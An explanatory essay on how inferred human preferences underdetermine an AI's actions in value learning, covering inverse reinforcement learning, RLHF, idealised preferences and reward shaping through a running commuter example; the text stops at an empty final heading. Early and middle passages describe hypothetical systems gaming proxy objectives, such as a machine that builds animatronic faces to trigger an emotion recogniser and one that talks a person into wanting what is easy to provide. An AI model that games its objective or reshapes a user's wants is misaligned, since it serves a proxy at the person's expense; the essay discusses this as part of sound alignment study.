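# Underdetermination of action by inferred human preferences in value learning

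## From observed behaviour to a choice of action

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should infer what people value from evidence such as their choices or their answers to questions, and then act on the result. Its supporters offer it as an alternative to writing the system's goals by hand. Philosophers call a question underdetermined when everything available for settling it leaves more than one possible answer. In value learning, the choice of action can be underdetermined at both steps, because the evidence about a person may fit several sets of preferences and a set of preferences may fit several courses of action.

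### Why learn values at all

The case for learning begins with the trouble people have in writing goals down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable machine whose whole goal is to find a process that removes cancer cells from a human body without harming the human. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Programmers can add prohibitions one by one, but the machine goes on searching for the highest score by whatever route is still open. Soares's other example is a proposal by Bill Hibbard for a machine that maximises positive human emotion, as a recogniser detects it in faces, voices and body language. The highest-scoring plan would be to mass-produce cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

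Both cases go wrong because something is left out. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If no attribute can fall below zero, a machine that maximises only revenue and engagement ends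 with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.

The theorem describes a worse outcome than the illustration does. If the neglected attributes can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually lowers the person's welfare below any given level. This result requires that the person always wants more of every attribute, and that gains on one attribute cannot make up for unlimited losses on another. Where those conditions fail, an incomplete objective may be harmless.

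Learning an objective seems promising because learning has worked for other things that nobody can write down. Soares gives the example of recognising a cat in a video, where no programmer can state the rule but a trained system picks it up from examples. Abbeel and Ng make a similar point about driving in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It may be hard to specify how to trade off speed, safety and comfort, but it is easy to watch someone who drives well. A learned objective can still be incomplete because, as Soares points out, a training set that covers every dimension its makers thought of may still miss one that matters.

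### The vocabulary, on one journey to work

Most of the terms in this field describe ordinary things. Suppose that Maya travels to work each day by bicycle or by bus.

A *preference* is a ranking of options. In dry weather, for example, Maya prefers cycling to the bus. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Maya's might give 10 to arriving after a dry ride, 8 to arriving by bus and 2 to arriving soaked. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, so setting off by bicycle can score well on a bright morning and badly in a storm. Machine-learning researchers usually add these numbers up over time. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "cycle if it is dry at eight, otherwise take the bus".

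Maya's *planner* is whatever turns what she wants into what she does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses this term and includes all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias in the planner. Formally, a planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, so *p(R)* = π. Maya's planner might include the habit of looking out of the window at eight and forgetting about the journey home. *Regret* is how much worse a policy or action does than the best one available. If she takes the bus, worth 8, on a day when cycling would have been worth 10, her regret is 2.

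An outsider sees only Maya's behaviour, so to learn her preferences he needs an assumption about her planner. The simplest is that she always picks the best option, in which case her choices reveal her preferences directly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this idea to economics and describe the looser version that AI researchers mostly use. *Noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random error:

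P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she chooses the best option approaches 1.

On a dry morning, cycling is worth 10 to Maya and the bus is worth 8. With β = 1, the odds that she cycles rather than takes the bus are exp(10) to exp(8), which is exp(2) to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so she cycles on 88 per cent of dry mornings. With β = 0.5 that share falls to 73 per cent, and with β = 3 it rises to more than 99 per cent.

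A value learner has to run this calculation backwards. From a record of 88 per cent cycling, it can work out only that β times the difference in value is about 2. Maya may be fairly reliable with a difference of 2, or half as reliable with a difference of 4. The record also fits a β of −1 and a preference for the bus, which would mean she usually picks the option she likes less. Researchers rule that out by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the record.

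Noisy rationality also treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities among those the formula leaves out. If Maya always forgets the evening forecast, she will get soaked whenever the weather turns, and a machine using the formula will infer that she doesn't much mind the rain.

### Two ways of collecting evidence

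Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The set includes a function that assigns zero reward to everything, because every policy is then optimal. To choose from this set, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that picks the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. The behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer that function to the others that fit it equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still treats this ambiguity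 as fundamental, and measures how large it is under each of the common models of behaviour.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people to compare options instead of observing how they act. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers, using the noisy-rationality formula with an added 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random, then trained the system to maximise that function. About an hour of judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a good hand-written reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for language models: train a model that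 can follow a user's questions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Lambert adds that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside methods that reward verifiably correct answers, and that its literature seldom mentions IRL, although the two problems are closely related.

### The two gaps

A value learner observes a person, makes an assumption about her planner, infers a set of preferences, and chooses an action based on those preferences. Different assumptions about the planner can lead to different preferences from the same observations, and a given set of preferences can support more than one action.

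The *evidence gap* arises when preferences are inferred from behaviour, because the evidence about a person is compatible with more than one set of preferences. Suppose a software assistant has a year's record of Maya's journeys, and she cycled on every dry day. She may love cycling, or she may hate paying bus fares. Both explanations fit the whole record, and while her circumstances stay the same, it makes no difference which is right. Then her employer offers a subsidy for moving closer to a cycle path. An assistant that has inferred a dislike of fares ignores the offer, while one that has inferred a love of cycling starts looking at flats.

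The *action gap* arises when the assistant chooses an action. It would remain even if the assistant knew Maya's preferences perfectly, because the same preferences can be compatible with more than one action. Say the assistant is choosing between two flats to recommend, one quiet but far from her office and the other noisy but close. Maya wants quiet and a short journey, but she neither ranks one flat above the other nor finds them equally good, so her preferences are *incomplete*. Whichever flat the assistant recommends, the choice depends on something other than her preferences. The same is true when she finds two options exactly equally good, though less is usually at stake.

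Current methods can hide this second gap. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people could answer that they were unable to compare two clips, and the researchers left those answers out of the data. The fitted reward function still gives every clip a number, so it ranks even the clips that people said they could not compare.

### Uncertainty, underdetermination and indeterminacy

Several different troubles can make it look as though a machine doesn't know what someone wants, and they call for different responses.

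Ordinary *uncertainty* comes from a lack of data. For example, we may not know whether Maya cycles because she enjoys it or because it saves money, but seeing whether she still cycles during a week of free bus travel would largely settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann put one well-known ambiguity of IRL in this category, because if a person always acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments resolves it.

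*Underdetermination* persists even after all of a person's behaviour has been observed. Suppose the buses become free and Maya keeps cycling. She may like cycling, or she might be happier on the bus and cycle only from a habit she has never examined. The first account explains her cycling by her reward function and the second by her planner. Both predict every ride she will ever take, so observing more rides won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this point into an impossibility result. Looking inside her head may not help either. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) describes reading the content of a system's values off its physical structure as an unsolved philosophical problem.

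Some underdetermination is harmless. Adding 5 to all of Maya's values changes neither her choices nor the assistant's. Christiano and colleagues learned a reward from comparisons, which don't determine its zero point, so they set the zero point by convention. Underdetermination becomes a problem when the possible values that fit a person's behaviour would lead the assistant to different actions.

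*Indeterminacy* means that there is no single answer to find. If nothing about Maya settles how much quiet is worth a ten-minute longer journey, further investigation by a machine cannot uncover the answer. She may form a view when asked, and that view may depend on how the question is put. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats this as normal, arguing that people construct preferences through interaction and do not merely reveal them. If so, an assistant's questions help to produce the preferences it later satisfies. Indeterminacy is hard to distinguish from underdetermination by observation, because in both cases the evidence never converges on one answer. Much of the dispute over value learning is about which of the two applies.

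### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much this underdetermination matters depends on how much of a person's preferences the machine is supposed to learn. Paul Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two kinds of learner. An ambitious learner learns someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. A narrow learner learns, for example, that she is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps with that.

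Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defines ambitious value learning in *What is ambitious value learning?* as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a machine maximising it can serve people better than they could serve themselves. To consider the idea in principle, he grants the machine unlimited computing power and data, even letting it place a person in simulated worlds with false memories to see what she does. Objections to the idea therefore cannot be answered by citing practical limits. In the companion essay *What is narrow value learning?* he describes narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. He treats narrowness as a matter of degree, so a system that learns which food someone likes is very narrow, while one that learns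 her life goals is hardly narrow at all. By that measure, a chat assistant whose users may ask it about anything is far from narrow.

Both gaps are smaller in narrow tasks. Whether Maya cycles for pleasure, to save money or out of habit, she wants her flat tyre mended this morning. Where preferences in such tasks are inconsistent or underdetermined, Christiano asks only that a machine do at least as well as the person and make improvements she would reliably recognise as improvements. He concedes that this standard has a limit, because a sufficiently clever machine could make long-term plans much better than any human plan, and people will want to use them. Someone then has to say what the plans are for, and Christiano doubts that there is always a unified "what I want" to appeal to.

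The argument about true preferences mainly concerns the ambitious end of the scale. Sotala says in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the field has no satisfactory definition of human values, and researchers have responded in four ways. Some think designers can define a person's true preferences in advance, for instance as what she would want if she were fully informed and had reflected carefully. Others think a machine can recover her preferences from her behaviour, given enough data and a good enough model of her mistakes. A third group thinks behaviour determines preferences only after someone adds a judgement about what counts as wanting and what counts as a mistake. A fourth thinks people have no complete set of true preferences to define or recover.

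## The view that true preferences can be defined in advance

A machine can learn about something only if its conclusions can be correct or incorrect. People who want to define true preferences in advance think that the designers of a value learner should specify, before learning starts, what would make its conclusions about preferences correct.

### Why a learner needs a target

Petersen uses a chess example to argue that a definition is needed. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, learned to protect its queen because games went better when it did. It would still give up the queen in any position where that led to a win, because winning was its final goal. It did not learn that goal. Petersen argues that no system could learn a final goal the way AlphaZero learned about queens, because a system needs some further standard of success to adjust a goal in response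 to feedback, and that standard is then its real final goal.

His proposed solution draws on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes a machine that considers many candidate utility functions, gives each a probability of being the correct one, and acts on the weighted average. A fixed "value criterion" determines which candidate is correct. In one of Bostrom's examples, the criterion is to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine keeps this goal while its beliefs about the envelope's contents change.

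A machine that serves Maya has to do what she prefers instead of what is written in the envelope, but her preferences aren't written down anywhere inside her. Unless someone says what would make a claim about her preferences true, the machine's probabilities aren't probabilities of anything, and more data won't help. This is the best argument for starting with a definition.

The definition can be abstract. Petersen's example is Scrooge, who seems to swap the goal of hoarding money for that of spreading cheer. We could equally say that he always wanted to be happy and changed his mind about what happiness involves. Petersen shares the worry that a vague goal is a strange thing to give a powerful machine, but he thinks a precise one would be worse, because human values are complex and vague.

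If a careless definition makes the machine's representation of its goal depend on how the world is, the machine can score well by changing the world until the goal looks easy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", after the fox who decides that he never wanted the grapes. For example, if the criterion is whatever Maya says she wants, the machine could score well by talking her into wanting something easy to provide.

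### Preferences in a world made of cells

*Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) is the most literal attempt at a definition. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy, as far as possible, the preferences of everyone affected by our actions. Economists had already formalized it mathematically, but they started with a list of agents and a utility function for each. Oesterheld points out that the physical world contains no such list. Brains obey the same laws as everything else, so a complete definition has to specify which objects are agents and how to derive their utility functions.

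He works with a cellular automaton, a simple artificial world, instead of real physics. It has a set of cells, a set of values each cell can take (such as on and off), and a rule that turns each state of the world into the next. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life. A *history* is the full sequence of states, starting from the first. A *structure* is a pattern of values on some finite set of cells, so in a big enough automaton a person would be an enormous structure. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each possible history.

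To decide whether a structure wants to maximise *u*, Oesterheld imagines meeting a very odd organism. We might put it in various surroundings and see what it tends to increase. Two cautions apply. Disorder increases almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so we wouldn't conclude that the organism wants disorder. We would also distrust a very complicated or specific goal that happened to fit. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, takes account of both:

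P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

Here *str@i* means that the structure exists at time step *i*. P(u) is the prior, or how plausible the goal is before observing the structure. P(str@i | u) is the likelihood, the probability that someone trying to maximise *u* would have chosen exactly this structure. Oesterheld imagines this chooser because we can't point to anything in a pattern of cells as its intention. He treats "this structure has the goal *u*" as equivalent to "whoever chose this structure was trying to maximise *u*".

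A structure's welfare in a history *h* is then the average of all the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities:

U(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h), summed over every possible u

Finally, Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step. The better history is the one with the higher total.

### A case with two utility functions

Suppose the world contains two switches, a red lamp, and a blue lamp. The red lamp lights only if both switches are on, and the blue lamp lights whether the switches are on or off. We find both switches on. One candidate utility function gives 1 to histories in which the red lamp is lit at step 10 and 0 to all others. The other does the same for the blue lamp.

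The pair of switches has four possible settings. A perfect chooser who wanted red light would certainly pick the one we found, so the likelihood is 1. A chooser who wanted blue light would have no reason to favour any setting, so the likelihood is 1/4. If both goals are initially equally plausible, the probability of red is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 80 per cent. Blue light is the less probable goal for the same reason that disorder was, which is that it occurs whatever the chooser does.

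Now suppose that something unforeseen forces a machine to put out one lamp before step 10. Counting only the pair of switches, keeping the red lamp is worth 0.8 and keeping the blue one 0.2, so the machine should keep the red. That advice depends on assumptions that the switches themselves don't settle:

| Assumptions | Probability that the goal is red | Value of keeping red | Value of keeping blue | Lamp to keep |
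|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors, perfect chooser | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Red |
| Prior of only 10% for red | 31% | 0.31 | 0.69 | Blue |
| Chooser makes random errors (noisy rationality, β = 1) | 66% | 0.66 | 0.34 | Red |
| Blue light scored from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | Blue |

The rescaling in the last row is legitimate, because multiplying a utility function by five changes none of the preferences it represents. Oesterheld raises the same problem for adding up the welfare of different individuals, using doubling as the example, and sets it aside. The problem also arises for a single individual, because the formula adds up rival guesses about what that individual wants.

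### What the formula leaves to its author

Oesterheld acknowledges most of these choices. He calls the prior "ultimately subjective" and suggests one that favours utility functions with short descriptions, though a description's length depends on the programming language. The likelihood needs an account of what a rational chooser would do, and philosophers still disagree about that. He also assumes that each structure has exactly one utility function, though he notes that some intuitively have several and others none.

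The formula appears to avoid the question of what counts as an agent by counting everything, which makes the question harder to see. Each switch is also a structure. Given that the other switch is on, a chooser who wanted red light would certainly turn this one on, and a chooser who wanted blue light would do so half the time, so the formula assigns each switch on its own a 2/3 probability of wanting red light. It counts the pair and then each switch again. A world of only ten cells contains 1,023 non-empty sets of cells, and each set holds a structure at every time step.

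Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures getting a constant utility function, which gives every history the same number and so affects no decision, but it's doubtful that they would get one. Take a block of 100 cells that are all on. If the goal were constant, every pattern would be equally likely, so the likelihood of this one would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. If the goal were "these cells are all on", the likelihood would be 1. A prior that favours short descriptions penalises the second goal for being longer, but by far less than a factor of 10³⁰. The formula therefore assigns the block a preference for its cells being on, which is already satisfied. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. He adds that this is hard to check, because no computer could calculate the formula even for a simulated automaton.

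The blogger niplav (2023) divides the general difficulty into two problems, identifying which physical systems have preferences and locating the preferences within them. If behaviour is the only test, every physical system has preferences, and any system in equilibrium has satisfied them. Evolution behaves enough like an agent to pass many tests, yet hardly anyone feels obliged to satisfy it by filling warehouses with DNA. Summing preference satisfaction over everyone who ever exists also gives a machine a reason to create beings that are easy to satisfy. Counting only the preferences that exist now may not remove the danger. If one of them were a preference for as many copies of itself as possible to exist, as niplav imagines, a machine satisfying existing preferences could fill the universe with systems that have that preference.

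Restricting the definition to human beings removes the blocks and the DNA, but it doesn't settle what a human preference is about. Petersen illustrates this with a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or it may have been after any small dark moving thing, in which case it made no mistake. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that there is a fact about which description is right. He adds that the more ways a creature has of sensing and responding to its surroundings, the fewer descriptions fit it. Maya has many more of these ways than a frog, so fewer descriptions fit her, but there may still be more than one.

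Oesterheld's definition is a rule of inference. A machine that applied it to Maya would start from a prior, assume something about her planner (the likelihood), and update on what it observed, much as an inverse reinforcement learner does. But someone who uses IRL may believe that Maya has a real utility function and that the result is an estimate of it. Oesterheld says that "true intentions" don't really exist in a purely physical world, which is close to the view that no one has true values. On his account the calculated average is Maya's welfare by definition, so there is nothing further for it to estimate. Two researchers with different priors have therefore defined her welfare differently, and no observation could show that one of them is wrong.

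### What a person would want if she knew more

A more popular kind of definition appeals to *idealised preferences*, or what a person would want under better conditions. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes one version, the full-information account. It goes back to John Stuart Mill, who proposed that one option is better for a person than another if she would prefer it after getting to know both. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton, among others, elaborated or endorsed accounts of this kind. Sobel gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it. Her actual desires don't reflect that eating pineapple would be good for her.

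The account claims that her informed desire *makes* pineapple good for her, rather than just being a reliable sign that pineapple is good for some other reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, made a similar proposal for machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would work out these wishes in the way that people would want, and give weight to those on which people would come to agree. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but the same idea can be applied to one person. Its appeal is that programmers don't need to know what people would want, because they specify a process and the machine works out the result.

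David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should improve the desires first. In an analogy that Sobel reports, Enoch says we replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery would be no defect. On Enoch's view, improving desires makes sense only if they are supposed to track some independent truth about what is good, and the full-information account denies that they are. He exempts versions that openly aim to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel replies that many of the account's leading supporters offered it as such a revision.

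Sobel's main reply is that information lets a person respond to the option itself and not to a false picture of it. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might clear her palate between samples and vary the order. We can do this without believing that one flavour is correct independently of her taste. The reply seems right to me, but it justifies only some of what the idealisers want. It supports telling Maya what a new job would really be like, but doesn't explain how to settle a conflict between two things she wants when she understands both, or why the preferences of the person she wishes she were should override her current ones.

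### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

If Maya's utility function were written down somewhere in her brain, a machine could read it and help her avoid mistakes in pursuing it, and nobody would need to idealise her preferences. Idealisation is meant to produce a coherent set of values for people whose wants are muddled and partly in conflict. But not every process that changes what someone wants is an improvement. Suppose Maya gives a tenth of her salary to charity, and a certain memoir, with no false statement in it, would persuade her to keep the money. Reading it might educate her or corrupt her. Her opinion after reading it can't settle which, because she would call it an education in either case.

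Critics of idealisation object that any attempt to pick the right process is circular. If the right process is the one an idealised Maya would choose, we need to know how to idealise her before we can find out which one that is. Requiring only that the person who comes out of a process approve of it is too weak, since successful brainwashing would pass. A panel of idealised Mayas could check each step, but the panel would need checking too.

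We could ask the actual Maya instead. That avoids the circularity, but she may be torn about how to reflect, just as she is torn about what to do. She may also choose the wrong method. If she found that her chosen method of reflection would make her stop caring about her friends, she might sensibly reject it. A definition that treats her present opinion about methods as final doesn't let her change her mind. It also gives her opinions about reflection authority over everything else she cares about, for no obvious reason.

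The best candidate for a neutral process is full information, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn from the world. The critics object that the result is indeterminate. Maya could know every fact and still not know how much her career matters compared with her friendships. The order in which she learned the facts could also affect which preferences she ended up with. And a fully informed being would be so unlike her that she might not recognise its concerns as hers, or see why she should obey it.

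Idealisers can reply that the different processes might converge, or that partial convergence is enough. Hardly any informed version of Maya would want to spend her life eating bricks, and if nearly all of them reject a plan, a machine has good reason not to carry it out. This is a strong reply, but it only supports ruling actions out, and the machine may still have to choose among several that remain.

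The charge of *passivity* is that idealisation overlooks the person's own role in deciding. Suppose Maya ought to do whatever she would do with full information. If she already has full information and asks what she ought to do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly her position, which is what she was trying to work out. At some point she has to make up her mind without looking up the answer. The problem is less serious for likes and dislikes, which people don't decide on, so it doesn't undermine the pineapple case. It matters more for a choice of career or way of life, where deciding may be part of what creates the preference. In those cases a machine can't compute the answer in advance, but it can show her what various better-informed versions of herself would advise and let her decide how much to listen.

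### Too many ideal selves

A related objection is that idealisation, even if it works, leaves a person with too many options. Information removes some options. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin, and no longer wants to once he learns that it contains petrol. But information also adds options, as it did with the pineapple. Once Maya knows about every life that she would love if she tried it, she has far more to choose from.

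Suppose Maya cares about clean air, her friends and interesting work. With full information and perfect consistency, she might become an engineer who designs tram networks, a campaigner who is often in court, or the owner of a village repair shop. A single ideal Maya might find all these lives equally good. Or each life might have its own ideal Maya, who is fully informed, makes no errors and thinks the others are wrong about what matters. In either case, her idealized preferences don't determine which life the actual Maya should choose.

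Choosing the ideal self who is most like her now raises two problems. Likeness could mean keeping the largest number of her present values or keeping the strongest ones, and these can favour different selves. Choosing by likeness also relies on her present wants, and the reason for idealising was that those may rest on mistakes.

The ideal selves could vote. Suppose there are nine. Four rank the options engineer, shop, campaigner; three rank them campaigner, shop, engineer; and two rank them shop, campaigner, engineer. If each has one vote, engineer wins with four. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, shop wins with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. The winner depends on the voting rule, so someone has to choose the rule, and also decide how many votes to give to ideal selves who are nearly identical. Even with a perfect rule, Maya could not work out the verdict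 for herself or feel much moved by it, which is awkward for a theory meant to keep what is good for her close to what she cares about.

The philosopher who developed this argument prefers a different solution, modelled on trusteeship. The actual Maya chooses which of her ideal selves to trust with authority over her life. It may seem odd to leave this choice to the least informed version of Maya. The defence is that idealisation has already removed factual and logical mistakes from every candidate, so none of them would have her drink petrol by mistake.

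This is an appealing account of how people deliberate, since they do ask what sort of person they want to become. But it is incomplete as a target for a value learner. No one could survey all their ideal selves, so a machine would have to predict which one Maya would choose if she could. The solution works only if there is a definite answer, and her choice might well depend on which self she met first. Any answer would rest on facts about the Maya who exists now, and the machine would have to infer it from evidence about her.

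### Prescribing axioms

Designers could also define only the rules that any acceptable set of preferences must obey, without specifying Maya's preferences themselves. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) defend a position of this kind in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*. They distinguish empirical alignment, which targets observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which derives its target from axioms stated in advance. They oppose using empirical alignment before a system is deployed but accept it for later corrections. Their main argument is that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them.

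Rodemann and colleagues also make a statistical argument, that a larger sample reduces random sampling error but leaves other errors in place. The people who supply judgements may not be the people the system will serve. People who decline to take part often differ from those who agree. Those who do answer tend to say yes, or to favour whichever option they saw first or last. Important influences on a person's choices may be missing from the data. Rodemann and colleagues also cite a finding that people's preferences in conversation with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey, though this doesn't show which preferences were the true ones.

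Transitivity is a good axiom for testing the approach. It requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which reduces the number of comparisons needed. Ten options make 45 pairs, but if Maya's preferences are transitive, the nine comparisons between neighbours in her ranking determine the other 36.

Transitivity alone can't determine which action to choose. Suppose Maya is looking at a quiet flat, a flat close to work and a cheap flat. If she always prefers one of any two, there are eight possible patterns of answers to the three comparisons. Transitivity rules out the two that are circular, and each flat comes first in two of the remaining six. The axiom can't give any flat an advantage, because it doesn't refer to quiet, distance or price and would hold just as well if the flats swapped names.

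The transitivity axiom also doesn't specify how to repair answers that violate it. Suppose Maya prefers the quiet flat to the close one, the close one to the cheap one, and the cheap one to the quiet one. At least one answer has to change to satisfy the axiom. If she reverses the third, the quiet flat comes first. If she reverses the first, the close flat does, and if she reverses the second, the cheap one does. Any of the three flats could therefore still be recommended. Maya could also say that she would rather keep all three answers than be consistent, and a designer who overrules her has made a judgement about what matters.

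Axioms with more content can select actions. In Constitutional AI, which Rodemann and colleagues count as prescriptive, developers train a language model to follow written principles about being helpful and harmless. A principle such as "never recommend a flat with a faulty boiler" decides some cases. But designers who write enough principles to decide every case are back to writing down goals by hand, and they risk leaving out something that matters. Rodemann and colleagues don't ask for that, and their definition lets axioms use observations. To rank three flats with sound boilers, a machine still needs information about how much Maya minds noise. That information has to come from her answers or behaviour, which are data that contain errors.

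## The view that preferences can be recovered from behaviour

People infer what their friends want by watching them and allowing for mistakes. If Maya comes home drenched, her friends conclude that she forgot the forecast, not that she enjoys being wet. Researchers who hope to recover preferences from behaviour want machines to make similar inferences, using far more evidence and an explicit model of what a person knows and what mistakes they make.

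The argument for this view is that a person's choices depend partly on what she wants, so they carry information about her preferences. Systematic mistakes needn't destroy that information. If bathroom scales always read two kilos too high, you can still work out your weight, provided you know about the error. In the earlier notation, Maya's behaviour is *p(R)*, and someone who knows her planner *p* can try to work backwards to her reward function *R*. This requires a good model of the planner, because an unknown planner is a separate source of ambiguity.

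### What a perfectly rational person leaves open

Suppose Maya makes no mistakes at all and the machine knows this. Her behaviour still fits many reward functions, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes exactly which ones. Let P_π be a table of the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one under her policy, and P_a the same table if she always took action *a*. Let γ be her discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which she multiplies reward for each step she has to wait for it. A reward function *R* makes her policy optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

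(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each situation if she keeps to her policy. The inequality means that no single departure from the policy would make her better off. The reward functions that satisfy it make up the feasible set. Further observations add inequalities and shrink the set, but a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality because it makes the left-hand side zero.

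In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) argue that much of this ambiguity is either superficial or can be resolved. They use the term *representational unidentifiability* for the ambiguity due to the zero reward and to harmless changes such as adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all, which no experiment can remove. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions predict the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but different behaviour in others.

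One illustration is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square *y* on some of those paths. Moving the walls helps distinguish the two explanations. In one rearranged maze the agent settles at *y*, which shows that it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four.

An experimenter with complete control over the environment could remove all experimental unidentifiability. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states. One environment can test many pairs at once, so each one halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way, then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent.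 If Maya's best outcome is a dry ride and her worst is a soaking, she will be indifferent between the bus and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of a dry ride. That places the bus three-quarters of the way up the scale, which matches her original values of 10 for the dry ride, 8 for the bus and 2 for the soaking. About 21 environments are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of 1 per cent.

Nobody has this much control over a person's life, and Amin and Singh call the assumption unrealistic. They also developed a method for choosing informative environments from a limited list. In their simulations, the agent lived on a ten-by-ten grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. When the agent was observed in a single maze, even the best results had an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. The guarantees also require the agent to behave optimally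 in every new environment, which would be difficult for a person unfamiliar with it.

### Potential shaping

Amin and Singh attach rewards to places. If rewards can attach to moves between places, rebuilding the maze leaves another ambiguity untouched. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) examined which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy alone. One such change is *potential shaping*. Give each state *s* any number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of zero for states where the task ends. Then add the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

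γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Apart from a positive change of scale, this is the only kind of change that is safe in every environment.

Suppose Maya can go straight from home to the office or stop at a café on the way. Her discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 for home, 10 for the café and 0 for the office.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
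| Home to café | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Café to office | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −2 |

Under the original rewards, going straight to the office is worth 5 and going via the café is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Under the shaped rewards, the totals are 3 and 7 + 0.9 × (−2) = 5.2. Both totals fall by 2, so the café route is still better by 2.2. Shaping adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so the potentials along any route cancel, except that of the starting point.

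The two reward functions nevertheless describe different people. The first Maya gets nothing out of reaching the café but likes arriving at work with a coffee. The second loves reaching the café and dislikes leaving it. We can't tell which she is by watching her commute, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she stops at the café on 90 per cent of mornings under both descriptions.

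A change in Maya's patience would distinguish the two sets of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first Maya gets 5 from going straight to work and 4 from going via the café, so she skips the coffee. The second Maya gets 3 and 6, so she still stops. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that trade some reward for more varied behaviour. They proved that observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolves the ambiguity. Varying the discount factor is hard with people, because an observer can't set how patient they are.

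### Which ambiguities matter for which use

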